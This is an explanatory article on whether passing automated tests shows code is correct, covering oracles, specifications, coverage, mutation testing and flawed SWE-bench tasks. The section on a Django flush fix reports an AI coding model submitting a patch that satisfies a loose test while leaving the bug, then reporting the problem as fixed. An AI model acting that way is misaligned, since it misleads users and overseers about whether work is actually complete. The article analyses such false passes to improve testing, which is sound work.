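# How far passing automated tests establishes that code is correct

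## What it means for code to be correct and for a test to pass

Automated testing means running code on chosen inputs and having another program compare the results with those the test's author expects. Software teams use it to find defects and to decide whether to merge or release code. When every test passes, they infer that the code is correct, but that inference can fail at several points.

A *program* is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out, and *code* is its text. A *specification* is a statement, formal or informal, of what the code should do. A *test* gives the code an input or an action and applies a rule to the response. An *oracle* is the rule, or other source, that determines whether the response is acceptable. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. A stimulus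 can be a typed value, a configuration setting or the contents of a database, and an observation can be the running time or the power consumed. A *test suite* is a collection of tests that a team runs together. A *regression test* is one that the team keeps and reruns after later changes to detect whether something that used to work has stopped working.

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code through a *pull request*, which is checked and reviewed before it is merged. *Continuous integration* (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing each proposed change, and many teams merge a change only if it passes. A *coding agent*, an AI system that edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps, may have written both the change and the tests.

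### A leap-year function and two tests

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except for century years not divisible by 400. Suppose a programmer implements this rule with the single line `y % 4 == 0`, which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The test suite has two tests, which check that 2023 gives false and 2024 gives true. Both pass, but the code is wrong for 1900 and 2100, where it gives true instead of false.

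| Year | The rule | The code | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | not a leap year | leap year | no |
| 2000 | leap year | leap year | no |
| 2023 | not a leap year | not a leap year | yes |
| 2024 | leap year | leap year | yes |
| 2100 | not a leap year | leap year | no |

The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, and the line gives the wrong answer for three years in each cycle. It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099.

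The missing century exception is a *fault*, a defect in the code. When somebody asks about 2100 and the function returns true, that is a *failure*, wrong behaviour at run time. "Bug" is the everyday word, mostly for the fault. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) add a step between the two. A fault first causes an error, a wrong internal state, and many errors never affect the system's visible behaviour. A fault that causes no error is called dormant. A booking system that handles only this century's dates, up to 2099, could carry the leap-year fault without ever failing because of it. An ordinary test observes behaviour, so it can reveal a fault only by provoking a failure, and tests of 2023 and 2024 leave this fault dormant.

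### Correct according to what

The same one-line function is incorrect under the calendar rule but correct under a specification that covers only the years 1901 to 2099. Correctness is therefore a relation between a program and a specification. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) write this relation as corr(p, s), which holds when program p is correct with respect to specification s. Their s is an ideal, the true requirements of the software, and they expect the written requirements of a real project to differ from it.

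The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used the word more narrowly. In *A position paper on Software Reliability* he called a program correct if it meets its stated specification, which he treated as a contract between the program's designer and its user. He regarded the program's suitability for the user's surroundings as a separate question, usually too vague for scientific treatment. Dijkstra would therefore call a program correct if it faithfully implements a bad requirement, while Staats and his co-authors would not. Dijkstra's usage has the advantage of separating errors in the program from errors in the specification, as long as people remember to check for both.

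Engineers call the two questions *verification* and *validation*. Verification checks whether the software matches its specification. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces "verification" to the Latin for truth and "validation" to the Latin for being worth something. According to the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, Barry Boehm suggested in 1984 that validation answers "am I building the right product?" and verification answers "am I building the product right?" Tests that a programmer derives from a specification address verification, so they cannot reveal that the specification left something out.

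Such omissions have destroyed spacecraft. Engineers knew that the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the landing legs deployed, but, according to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), the software requirements did not mention it. A program could meet every requirement and still treat the signal as contact with the ground. The lander did not survive its landing attempt. The paper also attributes the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket to specification and design errors in guidance software reused from the Ariane 4. As in the leap-year case, code that suits one set of requirements can be wrong under the next.

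Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, argues in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that even a formal proof establishes only that code conforms to its specification. The specification can itself be wrong, as one of his was. He specified a function that finds the element before a given value x in a list, or returns the last element if x comes first. His specification required x to be first whenever the returned value equals the last element. For the list [a, r, x, r], the right answer is r, which equals the last element even though x is not first, so the specification rejects a correct answer. It was a few lines long, and he noticed the mistake only when he checked the essay for errors.

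Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners write test plans but do not often write specifications, let alone formal ones. Even without a specification, passing the tests is not what makes code correct. People judge the code against something they have in mind, whether or not it is written down, and the tests are a sample of it. For example, the line `y == 2024` passes both tests in the leap-year suite, but nobody who wanted a leap-year function would accept it, because it is true only for 2024.

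### What testing can show, and when it can show more

The best-known statement about the limits of testing, in Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), follows from an argument about hardware. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which allows 2^54 possible pairs. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could therefore try only a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases.

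Although the machine will perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, Dijkstra argued that the circuit must get all of them right, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed. Programmers also reason about "the product" of two numbers without looking at the numbers, which is justified only if the circuit would multiply any pair correctly. From this, Dijkstra concluded that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

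The remark holds when the tester treats the program as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, and the tests omit at least one input for which the specification requires something. For any such set of passing tests, some other program gives the same outputs on the tested inputs and a wrong output elsewhere, so the results alone are not enough to distinguish the two. For example, the full calendar rule and `y % 4 == 0` give the same outputs for 2023 and 2024.

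If either condition does not hold, testing can show the absence of faults. Exhaustive testing is the clearest exception. If the leap-year function accepts only the years 1 to 9999, a loop can try all of them in well under a second, and the one-line version would fail on 75 of them. Passing every test shows that the function is correct only if each result depends on the input alone, not on the clock or earlier calls, and somebody supplies 9,999 right answers.

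The other exception requires reading the code instead of treating it as a black box. In *On the reliability of programs* Dijkstra recommended studying a mechanism's internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, the rest must work too. Wayne describes the same method, in which the tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that a correct answer for one member of a class implies correct answers for the rest, and then tests one member of each class. For example, the result of `y % 4 == 0` depends only on the remainder after division by 4. The code's results therefore repeat every 400 years, as the calendar rule does, so 400 tests, one for each year of a cycle, establish whether the code is correct for every year. Without reading the code, a tester could not be certain from 400 passing tests that it handles year 401 correctly.

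Computers are now fast enough to test every case in Dijkstra's example, but his argument still holds. At a billion tests a second, 2^54 cases take about 208 days, and a thousand machines working together would finish in five hours. But a function that takes two 64-bit integers, an ordinary size today, has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all would take a billion such machines about 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Most programs take larger inputs than two integers, such as text, files or long sequences of requests, and their behaviour also depends on what they have stored.

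A small doubt about each component can become a large doubt about the whole program. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. If faults are independent, a program with a thousand components, each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, has about a 37 percent chance of being correct.

The remark's claim that testing shows the presence of bugs also needs a condition, because a failed test shows only that the code and the oracle disagree. Somebody still has to find out which of them is wrong. Staats and colleagues give the example of an oracle that expects 1⅓ from a program that returns 1.3334. If the application needs no greater accuracy, the program is correct but the test fails. Rejecting correct code is called a *false fail*, and accepting incorrect code is called a *false pass*. Wayne's view that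 tests can miss bugs but cannot raise false alarms is therefore too generous. Wayne is more convincing about effort, arguing that a little testing may turn up a real bug, while a little formal proof seldom yields much.

### The argument from a pass to correctness

A team that merges a change because its tests passed relies, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with five premises.

1. The specification describes what people want. If it does not, the code may meet it exactly and still do the wrong thing.
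2. The checks really ran on the code that the team is about to merge. If they did not, the pass is evidence about other code, or about none.
3. The expected answers are right. If they are not, wrong code can pass and right code can fail.
4. The tests would have exposed a fault. If they would not, a pass is what one would see with or without the fault.
5. Code and checks do not agree for some reason other than correctness. If they do, the pass may reflect a shared mistake, or code made to fit the tests.

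Conclusion: the code is correct.

Staats and his co-authors write o(t, p) when oracle o passes program p on test t, and corr_t(t, p, s) when p behaves as specification s requires on that test. An oracle is *sound* if o(t, p) always implies corr_t(t, p, s). Staats and his colleagues point out that passing a test proves the program correct for that case only if the oracle is sound, and that oracles in practice rarely are. Some contain a wrong expected answer, which breaks premise 3. Others inspect only part of the output, so a failure during the test can go unnoticed, which breaks premise 4.

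A correct program behaves correctly on every test, but passing every test proves a program correct only if the oracle is sound and the tests include every possible one. Otherwise, Premise 4 is needed to infer from the cases tried that the program is correct on all the others. Teams look for evidence for this premise in *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests execute, and in *mutation score*, the share of small deliberate faults that the tests catch. Premise 2 does not appear in the formulas because the letter p stands for the same program throughout, but in a busy project the version that CI tested can differ from the version that reaches users.

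Read strictly, premise 4 makes premise 5 redundant, because if the tests would expose any fault, it does not matter where the code came from. But unless the tests are exhaustive, nobody knows that premise 4 holds in that strict form. A team has only a general impression that its tests catch the usual sort of mistake, and premise 5 assumes that any mistake in the code at hand is of that sort. The line `y == 2024` is a different sort of mistake. It is a *plausible patch*, a change that passes the given tests whether or not it is correct, and an author who looked at the two tests and wrote the shortest code that satisfied them could well write it.

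For the original leap-year function, only premise 4 of the argument is false. The calendar rule is the one people want, we may suppose that the tests ran on the right code, and both expected answers are correct, but neither test involves a century year. One more test, for 1900 with the expected answer false, would have exposed the fault. A programmer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year might also add a test for 1900, but with the expected answer true. All three tests would then pass, and the new one would fail once somebody corrected the function.

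## Where the expected answer comes from

The third premise of the argument, that the expected answers are right, is easy to satisfy for the leap-year function because anyone can look up the calendar. Most software has no such reference. A computer can generate a million test inputs in a second, but a person or program must still judge each output. Researchers call this difficulty the *oracle problem*. According to Barr and colleagues, the term "test oracle" first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978, and research on judging outputs has lagged behind research on generating inputs ever since.

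### Programs without a practical oracle

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker gave the classic account of the problem in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if somebody could in theory work out the right output but only with impractical effort. She described three kinds of such program:

- Programs that people write to find out an answer. If they already knew the answer, they would not need the program.
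- Programs that produce too much output for anybody to check all of it.
- Programs whose tester misunderstands what they should do. The tester then compares the output with a different specification from the one the program has to meet.

The leap-year function is of the last kind for a programmer who mistakenly expects it to return true for 1900. The programmer could check the answer against a calendar but sees no reason to.

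Weyuker thought it unusual for an oracle to be "pragmatically attainable or even to exist". Testers instead rely on *partial oracles*, which can rule out some wrong answers without supplying the right one. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner gives the example of multiplying 1.465732 by 2.74312. Few people know the product offhand, but anybody can reject 7,000,000. The same rough judgment would not rule out 4.5, although the product is about 4.02.

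### Accepting wrong behaviour and rejecting right behaviour

Barr and colleagues define an oracle mathematically. A *test activity sequence* consists of what a tester does to a system and observes in response, such as giving the leap-year function 1900 and observing true. An oracle D is a partial function from such sequences to true or false, which means that it may have no verdict on some sequences. True means that the behaviour is acceptable. The *ground truth* G is an imaginary oracle that has a verdict on every sequence and is always right. Nobody can know G except in trivial cases, but it gives a standard for judging real oracles. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a) for every sequence a, and *complete* if the converse holds, so that D accepts whatever is right.

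An oracle is unsound if it accepts some wrong behaviour, which can cause a false pass, and incomplete if it rejects some right behaviour, which can cause a false fail. A single wrong expected answer, such as true for whether 1900 was a leap year, makes an oracle both, because it accepts code that returns true and rejects code that correctly returns false.

Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. An oracle can easily be made sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything, but it would then be useless.

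The definition allows an oracle to give no verdict, but automated tests usually have to end in a pass or a fail, and test frameworks normally report a pass when no check fails. A test that calls the leap-year function with 1900 and never checks the result will pass. Most tests leave nearly everything a program does unchecked. Kaner draws on an argument by Doug Hoffman, a specialist in test automation, that nobody can fully specify the state of a computer before or after a test. A test that checks only whether a program adds 2 and 2 to get 4 would pass even if the program took ten hours, deleted a file or failed to release memory.

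Checking more of the state helps only up to a point, because each diagnostic command changes the state that the next one will inspect. Hoffman's argument also covers false fails. Suppose a test requires a printer to print a page within a minute, but another computer has just sent the printer a long document. The page comes out late and the test fails, although the printer worked correctly. An automated comparison would make both kinds of mistake, which a person watching would probably avoid.

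### Specifications and assertions

The most direct source of expected answers is a formal specification, which states the acceptable behaviour in a language that a computer can evaluate. Barr and colleagues give the example of a stack, where the most recently added item is always removed first, from DAISTS, an early system for testing data structures. An equation requires that adding an item and then removing one leaves the stack unchanged, unless the stack was already full, because then the new item does not fit and the removal takes away an older one. DAISTS runs the implemented operations and compares the result with the equation. If they disagree, either the implementation or the equation is wrong.

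Even a formal specification may omit some of the behaviour developers care about, because it has to simplify. Somebody must also decide when a program's concrete output matches the specification's abstract result, and a strict comparison can reject correct code. Barr and colleagues mention models of embedded systems, the computers inside machines, which produce false failures when the real system's timing differs slightly from the model's.

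An *assertion* is a small piece of specification inside the code, a condition that the computer checks whenever execution reaches it. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing, who wanted developers to write assertions and separate testers to check them. Programmers now typically write assertions along with the code. A programmer might add to the leap-year function the assertion that any year for which it returns true is divisible by 4. This assertion is correct, but the faulty function can never violate it, because the function is wrong only about century years and the assertion omits the rule for them.

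### A second program or an earlier version

Without a specification that a computer can evaluate, a tester can run a second program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Davis and Weyuker called an independently written second program a *pseudo-oracle*, and the technique is also known as *differential testing*. It suits programs written to find unknown answers, because the tester doesn't need to know the answers in advance. The second program can be slow and simple, since it will be used only for testing. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) reviewed 137 papers and found several ways to avoid writing a second program, such as using another product with the same function or searching online code repositories. For example, a correct calendar library could supply every expected answer for an exhaustive test of the leap-year function.

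The comparison misses any input on which both programs make the same mistake, which can happen even when separate teams wrote them. Microsoft Excel, for example, treats 1900 as a leap year to stay compatible with an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3. If a tester used Excel as the second program, its output would match the faulty function's for 1900 but not for 2100.

When the outputs differ, the tester still has to find out which program is wrong. With three or more programs, the tester can accept the majority output, but Patel and Hierons point out that a correct program can be outvoted.

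The easiest second program to obtain is the previous version of the same one. Regression testing relies on it, and Barr and colleagues distinguish three situations by the purpose of the change. If a change should leave existing behaviour alone, the old version's answers remain a good guide. If it adds a feature, the old version has no answers for the new behaviour, and somebody must supply them. If the requirements themselves have changed, some of the old answers are now wrong and the new oracle has to override them. The old version is also a poor guide wherever it was already faulty. Tests that record the one-line function's current output, for example, would pass now and fail once the fault was fixed.

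### Relations between outputs

*Metamorphic testing* checks whether a program's answers to several related inputs are consistent, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any of them. The usual example, given in *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the size of the network, so checking that a path is the shortest may be infeasible. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest path from a to b must be as long as the shortest path from b to a, so the program is faulty if it returns paths of different lengths.

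Chen and colleagues define a *metamorphic relation* as a necessary property of the intended function that involves two or more inputs and their outputs. The tester starts with a source input, uses the relation to construct one or more follow-up inputs, runs the program on all of them and checks whether the relation holds. The relation need not be an equation. For example, removing one of several alternative conditions from a database search should return a subset of the original results.

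An obvious relation for the leap-year function is that it should give the same answer for years y and y + 400. The correct function satisfies this relation, but so does the faulty `y % 4 == 0`, because the results of both repeat every 400 years. Checking the relation for every year would therefore never reveal the fault.

Another relation, that any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years, does expose the fault. Of the 400 years, 100 are divisible by 4. Four of these are century years, and only one of the four is a leap year, so the correct total is 100 − 4 + 1 = 97. The faulty function counts 100. The tester needs to know only how many leap years there should be, not which years they are.

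A function can satisfy both of these relations and still be wrong. A programmer might confuse the remainders and write a function that, in every 400-year cycle, makes a year like 2100 a leap year instead of one like 2000. The function would still repeat every 400 years and count 97 leap years in each cycle. Some relations also sound plausible but are false. For example, years y and y + 4 do not always agree, since the correct function gives true for 1896 and false for 1900.

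| Relation | Correct function | `y % 4 == 0` | 2100 in place of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years y and y + 400 agree | holds | holds | holds |
| Any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years | holds | fails, with 100 | holds |
| Years y and y + 4 agree | fails | holds | fails |

The false relation in the last row rejects the correct function and accepts the original faulty one. Whoever chooses the relations therefore needs to understand the specification. The number 97 depends on the century exception, and a tester who did not know about it would have expected 100.

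How many faults metamorphic testing finds depends heavily on the relations used. Chen and colleagues report a study of six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations revealed at least 90 percent of the faults that a full oracle could detect. Across the wider literature, Patel and Hierons found mutation scores from 5 to 100 percent, and they explain part of the difference by how tightly a relation constrains the output. A relation that requires the output to be exactly twice the input rules out more wrong outputs than one that only requires the output to be greater than 2.

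Metamorphic testing has also found faults in software that people had already tested or used heavily. Chen and colleagues describe its use on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Researchers ran a program on an input, deleted the statements that the run had not executed, and compiled both versions. The two versions should behave identically on that input, so any difference meant the compiler was at fault. This relation exposed more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two popular C compilers. An earlier group using other relations had found only one fault in GCC and one in another compiler. Metamorphic testing also found new faults in three of the seven Siemens programs, a small set that testing researchers had studied for about twenty years.

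### Crashes and human judgment

Crashing, freezing and using up all available memory are wrong in almost any program, so a test can detect these faults without knowing what the program is for. Barr and colleagues call this an *implicit oracle*. *Fuzzing*, a common way to find security vulnerabilities, relies on it. A fuzzing tool runs a program on large numbers of random inputs and reports any that cause a crash or a similar anomaly. But an implicit oracle detects only faults that cause such anomalies. The faulty leap-year function returns promptly for every year, so a fuzzer would never report it.

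When no other source is available, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct. People can draw on unwritten expectations and notice problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are slow and make mistakes. For example, a tool called Daikon observes a program as it runs and proposes conditions that seem always to hold, and a person then has to remove the false ones. Barr and colleagues describe a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect conditions Daikon proposed for a set of Java programs.

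In another study that Barr and colleagues cite, people judged test cases faster and more accurately when the input text resembled real language instead of random characters. An attempt to crowdsource the task showed that paid online workers could do it, but only if they received enough documentation to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### A test that checked whether a flush had happened

A test can have a correct expected answer and still check too little. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) analyses such a case in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Programs often collect output in memory and send it in batches, and a *flush* immediately sends whatever has accumulated. Django has a wrapper object that passes output to an underlying stream. Flushing the wrapper had no effect on that stream, so a progress message such as "Working..." might not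 appear until later. The repair had to make the wrapper forward the flush.

The test for the repair replaces the underlying stream with a stand-in that records the calls it receives. The test writes "Working...", flushes explicitly, writes "OK", and then asserts that the stand-in received a flush. The assertion does not check when the flush arrived or which operation caused it.

Gao gave the problem to two AI coding models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, each under two sets of conditions. Both times, Qwen produced the same patch, which added a flush to every write but left the explicit flush operation broken. The two writes in the test each triggered a flush, so the assertion held. The patch also passed the other official checks Gao had selected, and Qwen reported the problem as fixed. Devstral made the explicit flush work.

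Gao then traced where the flushes came from and wrote a stricter check. It clears the stand-in's record after the write, calls the explicit flush and looks for a new call. Qwen's patch failed this check. The patch also broke writes to output objects that have no flush operation. These writes had worked before but now raised an error.

| Version of the code | Django's test | Explicit flush reaches the stream | Output that cannot flush |
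|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | no | works |
| Official repair | passes | yes | works |
| Qwen's patch | passes | no | raises an error |
| Devstral's patch | passes | yes | works |

Django's test distinguishes the original code from the official repair, as its author would naturally have checked, but it gives Qwen's and Devstral's patches the same result. In Barr's terms, the assertion is unsound because it passes on a run in which the explicit flush did nothing.

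The assertion is loose even for the correct repair. When Gao removed the explicit flush from the test, the official repair still passed. Python appears to have flushed the stream when it disposed of the wrapper, because the extra flush disappeared when Gao bypassed the writes and kept the wrapper in memory. The case involves one issue and one distinct faulty patch, so it shows how such a false pass can happen but not how often.

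### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also require too much. The most detailed evidence comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a report of a bug or a request for a change, that the project has already resolved through a pull request. An AI model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change. That change must then pass every test in two sets that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that existing behaviour still works.

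The project's developers thus had one particular solution in front of them when they wrote the tests, while the model has only the issue. In 2024 the AI developer OpenAI tried to remove the problems for which this was unfair. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of these had other faults. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 when it runs the benchmark because they do not run reliably on its computers. Some of their tests need network access, for example, and can fail whatever the model has written.

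OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4 percent) had serious flaws in the tests, the problem description or both.

In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One problem is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type information when it draws diagrams. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer happened to create. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check any behaviour.

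In another 26 problems, the tests checked for functions that the description did not request. One such problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where one pull request fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. Whether such a test is wrong depends on the specification, since the same test was right for the original pull request and wrong for the benchmark's narrower description. OpenAI first called this mismatch a "wide" test and later an "underspecified" prompt, which places the fault in the description instead of the test.

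The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that a capable model had often failed, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the full 500. Selecting problems that the model often failed is also a poor way to find false passes, because when tests accept wrong code, the model appears to have solved the problem.

A model that passes an unfair test may have seen the solution in training. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so the model had evidently memorized the real change from its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench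 Pro.

It later withdrew that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the 731. Separately, five engineers examined each of the same tasks and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken overall. The remaining 445 tasks did not receive this closer review, so the audit could have missed flaws in them.

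Some of the broken tasks let incomplete solutions pass because their tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the review by agents. Models' scores also show that some broken tasks can be passed. The best models had passed 80.3 percent of the same 731 tasks and failed the other 19.7 percent. Even if every failure was on a broken task, and only 27.4 percent of tasks were broken, the broken tasks they passed must make up at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark, or about 56 tasks.

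OpenAI ran both audits and has an interest in the result, since tests that reject correct code make its models look less capable than they are. The individual examples are easier to trust than the totals, because anyone can compare the pylint test with the issue and see that the function's name appears only in the test. The totals depend on judgments about what a programmer could reasonably infer from a description, and OpenAI's two groups of reviewers differed by 49 tasks.

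## Whether the tests would have noticed a fault

Tests with correct expected answers still miss a fault if none of their inputs triggers it. The two leap-year tests expect the right answers for 2023 and 2024, but the function is still wrong for 1900. The fourth premise of the argument, that the tests would have exposed a fault, is hard to check directly because nobody knows in advance which faults the code contains. Teams rely instead on an *adequacy criterion*, a rule for deciding whether a test suite is thorough enough.

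Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, describe two ways to use a rule for judging whether a program has been tested enough. A stopping rule takes a program, a specification and a test set, and gives a yes or no. A measurement gives a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of lines that the tests execute, and a team can turn it into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold. Either way, the result does not depend on whether the program's outputs were correct.

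### Criteria that would make a pass conclusive

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out what a criterion for selecting tests would need for a pass to prove a program correct. Bougé restates their idea in logic in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (1985). OK(d) means that the program behaves correctly on input d. A test set is a set of inputs, and it succeeds if OK(d) holds for every input in it. A criterion determines which test sets are allowed.

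- A criterion is *reliable* if the test sets it admits all agree, so that either all of them succeed or none does.
- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one admitted test set fails.

Suppose a criterion is both valid and reliable, and one test set it admits succeeds. If the program were wrong anywhere, some admitted test set would fail, because the criterion is valid. Every admitted set would then fail, because the criterion is reliable. One succeeded, so the program is correct.

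Whether a criterion has these properties depends on the program. For the faulty function `y % 4 == 0`, three simple criteria give three different results:

| Criterion | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| One year divisible by 4 and one year that is not | no | yes |
| Any two years from 1901 to 2099 | yes | no |
| At least one century year not divisible by 400 | yes | yes |

A tester who requires one multiple of 4 and one other year may choose 2024 and 2023, which pass, or 1900 and 2023, which do not. Tests that use only years from 1901 to 2099 always pass, so their results are consistent but never reveal the fault. Requiring a year like 1900 exposes the fault every time, but a tester would think of this only after remembering the rule that the programmer forgot. This requirement also works only for this fault. If the programmer had remembered the century rule but forgotten its exception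 for years like 2000, testing 1900 alone would pass and testing both 1900 and 2000 would fail. Both choices meet the requirement, so it would be unreliable.

Zhu and his co-authors cite a result by Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. Having just one of the properties is therefore no achievement. If a criterion is not valid, the program has a fault that no admitted test set exposes. All the admitted sets then succeed, and because their results agree, the criterion is reliable.

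No practical criterion is both reliable and valid for every program. Dijkstra's argument implies that any test set that isn't exhaustive lets some wrong program pass, and a criterion that admits that set is either unreliable or invalid for that program. Zhu and colleagues report that William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion has both properties, even if it inspects the code before choosing the tests. People can still find a suitable criterion for a particular program, as in the earlier argument that 400 years are enough for the leap-year function. Bougé points out that testing this way is a kind of proof, in which running the tests is only the mechanical part.

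In *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, Bernot therefore asks testers to write down their assumptions. A test set should come with an oracle and a list of hypotheses about the program, chosen so that the program is correct exactly when the hypotheses hold and the tests succeed. A tester could assume that the program is correct and run no tests, or assume almost nothing and have to test every input. Most testing falls in between and relies on *uniformity hypotheses*, which state that if the program is right for one member of a class of inputs, it is right for all of them. The tests of 2023 and 2024 would prove the leap-year function correct if being right for 2024 meant being right for every multiple of 4. Writing this assumption down makes it easy to check against a calendar, which shows that it is false.

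### Coverage

Most teams settle for counting how much of the code the tests execute. *Statement coverage* is the share of statements that at least one test executes. *Branch coverage* is the share of the possible jumps from one part of the code to another, such as the two ways out of an "if". The difference shows up when the leap-year function is written out at greater length:

```
leap = False
if y % 4 == 0:
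    leap = True
return leap
```

A test of 2024 executes all four lines, so it achieves full statement coverage on its own. Full branch coverage also needs a year such as 2023, for which the program skips the third line. *Path coverage* requires the tests to follow every route from the start of the program to its end, which is usually impossible because a loop can create an unlimited number of routes.

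Other criteria look inside a single decision. The full calendar rule combines three conditions:

`(y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0) or y % 400 == 0`

| Year | Divisible by 4 | Not divisible by 100 | Divisible by 400 | Leap year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | false | true | false | false |
| 2024 | true | true | false | true |
| 1900 | true | false | false | false |
| 2000 | true | false | true | true |

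*Condition coverage* requires each condition to be true in some test and false in another. The years 2023 and 2000 are enough. A tool that counts only the conditions the computer evaluates would also require 2024, because the computer stops evaluating an expression once its result is determined. Neither version requires 1900.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires a stricter criterion, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. In the table, 2023 and 2024 show this for divisibility by 4, 2024 and 1900 for divisibility by 100, and 1900 and 2000 for divisibility by 400. MC/DC therefore needs all four years, which are also the only four kinds of year in the calendar. With n conditions, MC/DC can need as few as n + 1 tests,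 while trying every combination takes 2^n.

The faulty function omits the century rule and has only one condition, so testing it with 2023 and 2024 achieves full statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC. If the code had included the rule, MC/DC would have required a test with a year like 1900.

Coverage also records only that a line ran. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) notes that a test suite with no oracles, meaning no checks on the results, can reach 100 percent. Two tests that call the leap-year function with 2023 and 2024 and ignore the answers would do so. A test that checks the answer may still miss a fault if it uses a value for which the faulty line gives the right result. If a program subtracts two numbers when it should add them, a test that gives it 3 and 0 runs the faulty line and passes, because both operations give 3.

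### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* measures whether the tests react to faults, by putting small ones into the code on purpose. In SE Radio's *Goran Petrovic on Mutation Testing at Google* (2024), the Google engineer Goran Petrović gives the example of replacing a + b with a − b. If every test still passes, the tests may cover the line but they do not check it. The procedure has four steps:

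1. Run the tests on the original code and confirm that they pass.
2. Copy the code and make one small change. The altered copy is called a *mutant*.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have *killed* the mutant. Otherwise it survives.
4. Repeat with many other changes. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original.

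For the faulty leap-year function and its two tests, some typical mutants give these results:

| Mutant | 2023, expected false | 2024, expected true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y % 4 != 0` | true | false | killed |
| `y % 5 == 0` | false | false | killed |
| `y % 4 == 1` | false | false | killed |
| `y % 2 == 0` | false | true | survives |
| `y % 4 <= 0` | false | true | survives |

A tool that happened to make only the mutants `!= 0`, `% 5` and `== 1` would report a perfect score. If it also made `% 2`, that mutant would survive and reveal that no test covers an even year that is not divisible by 4. Adding a test for 2022, with the expected answer false, kills this mutant.

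No test can kill the mutant `y % 4 <= 0`. A remainder after division by 4 is never negative, so this *equivalent mutant* gives the same answer as the original for every year. Somebody has to recognise equivalent mutants before the score is meaningful, and no algorithm can do this in every case. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, put the usual share of equivalent mutants at about 10 to 15 percent for tools that follow fixed rules.

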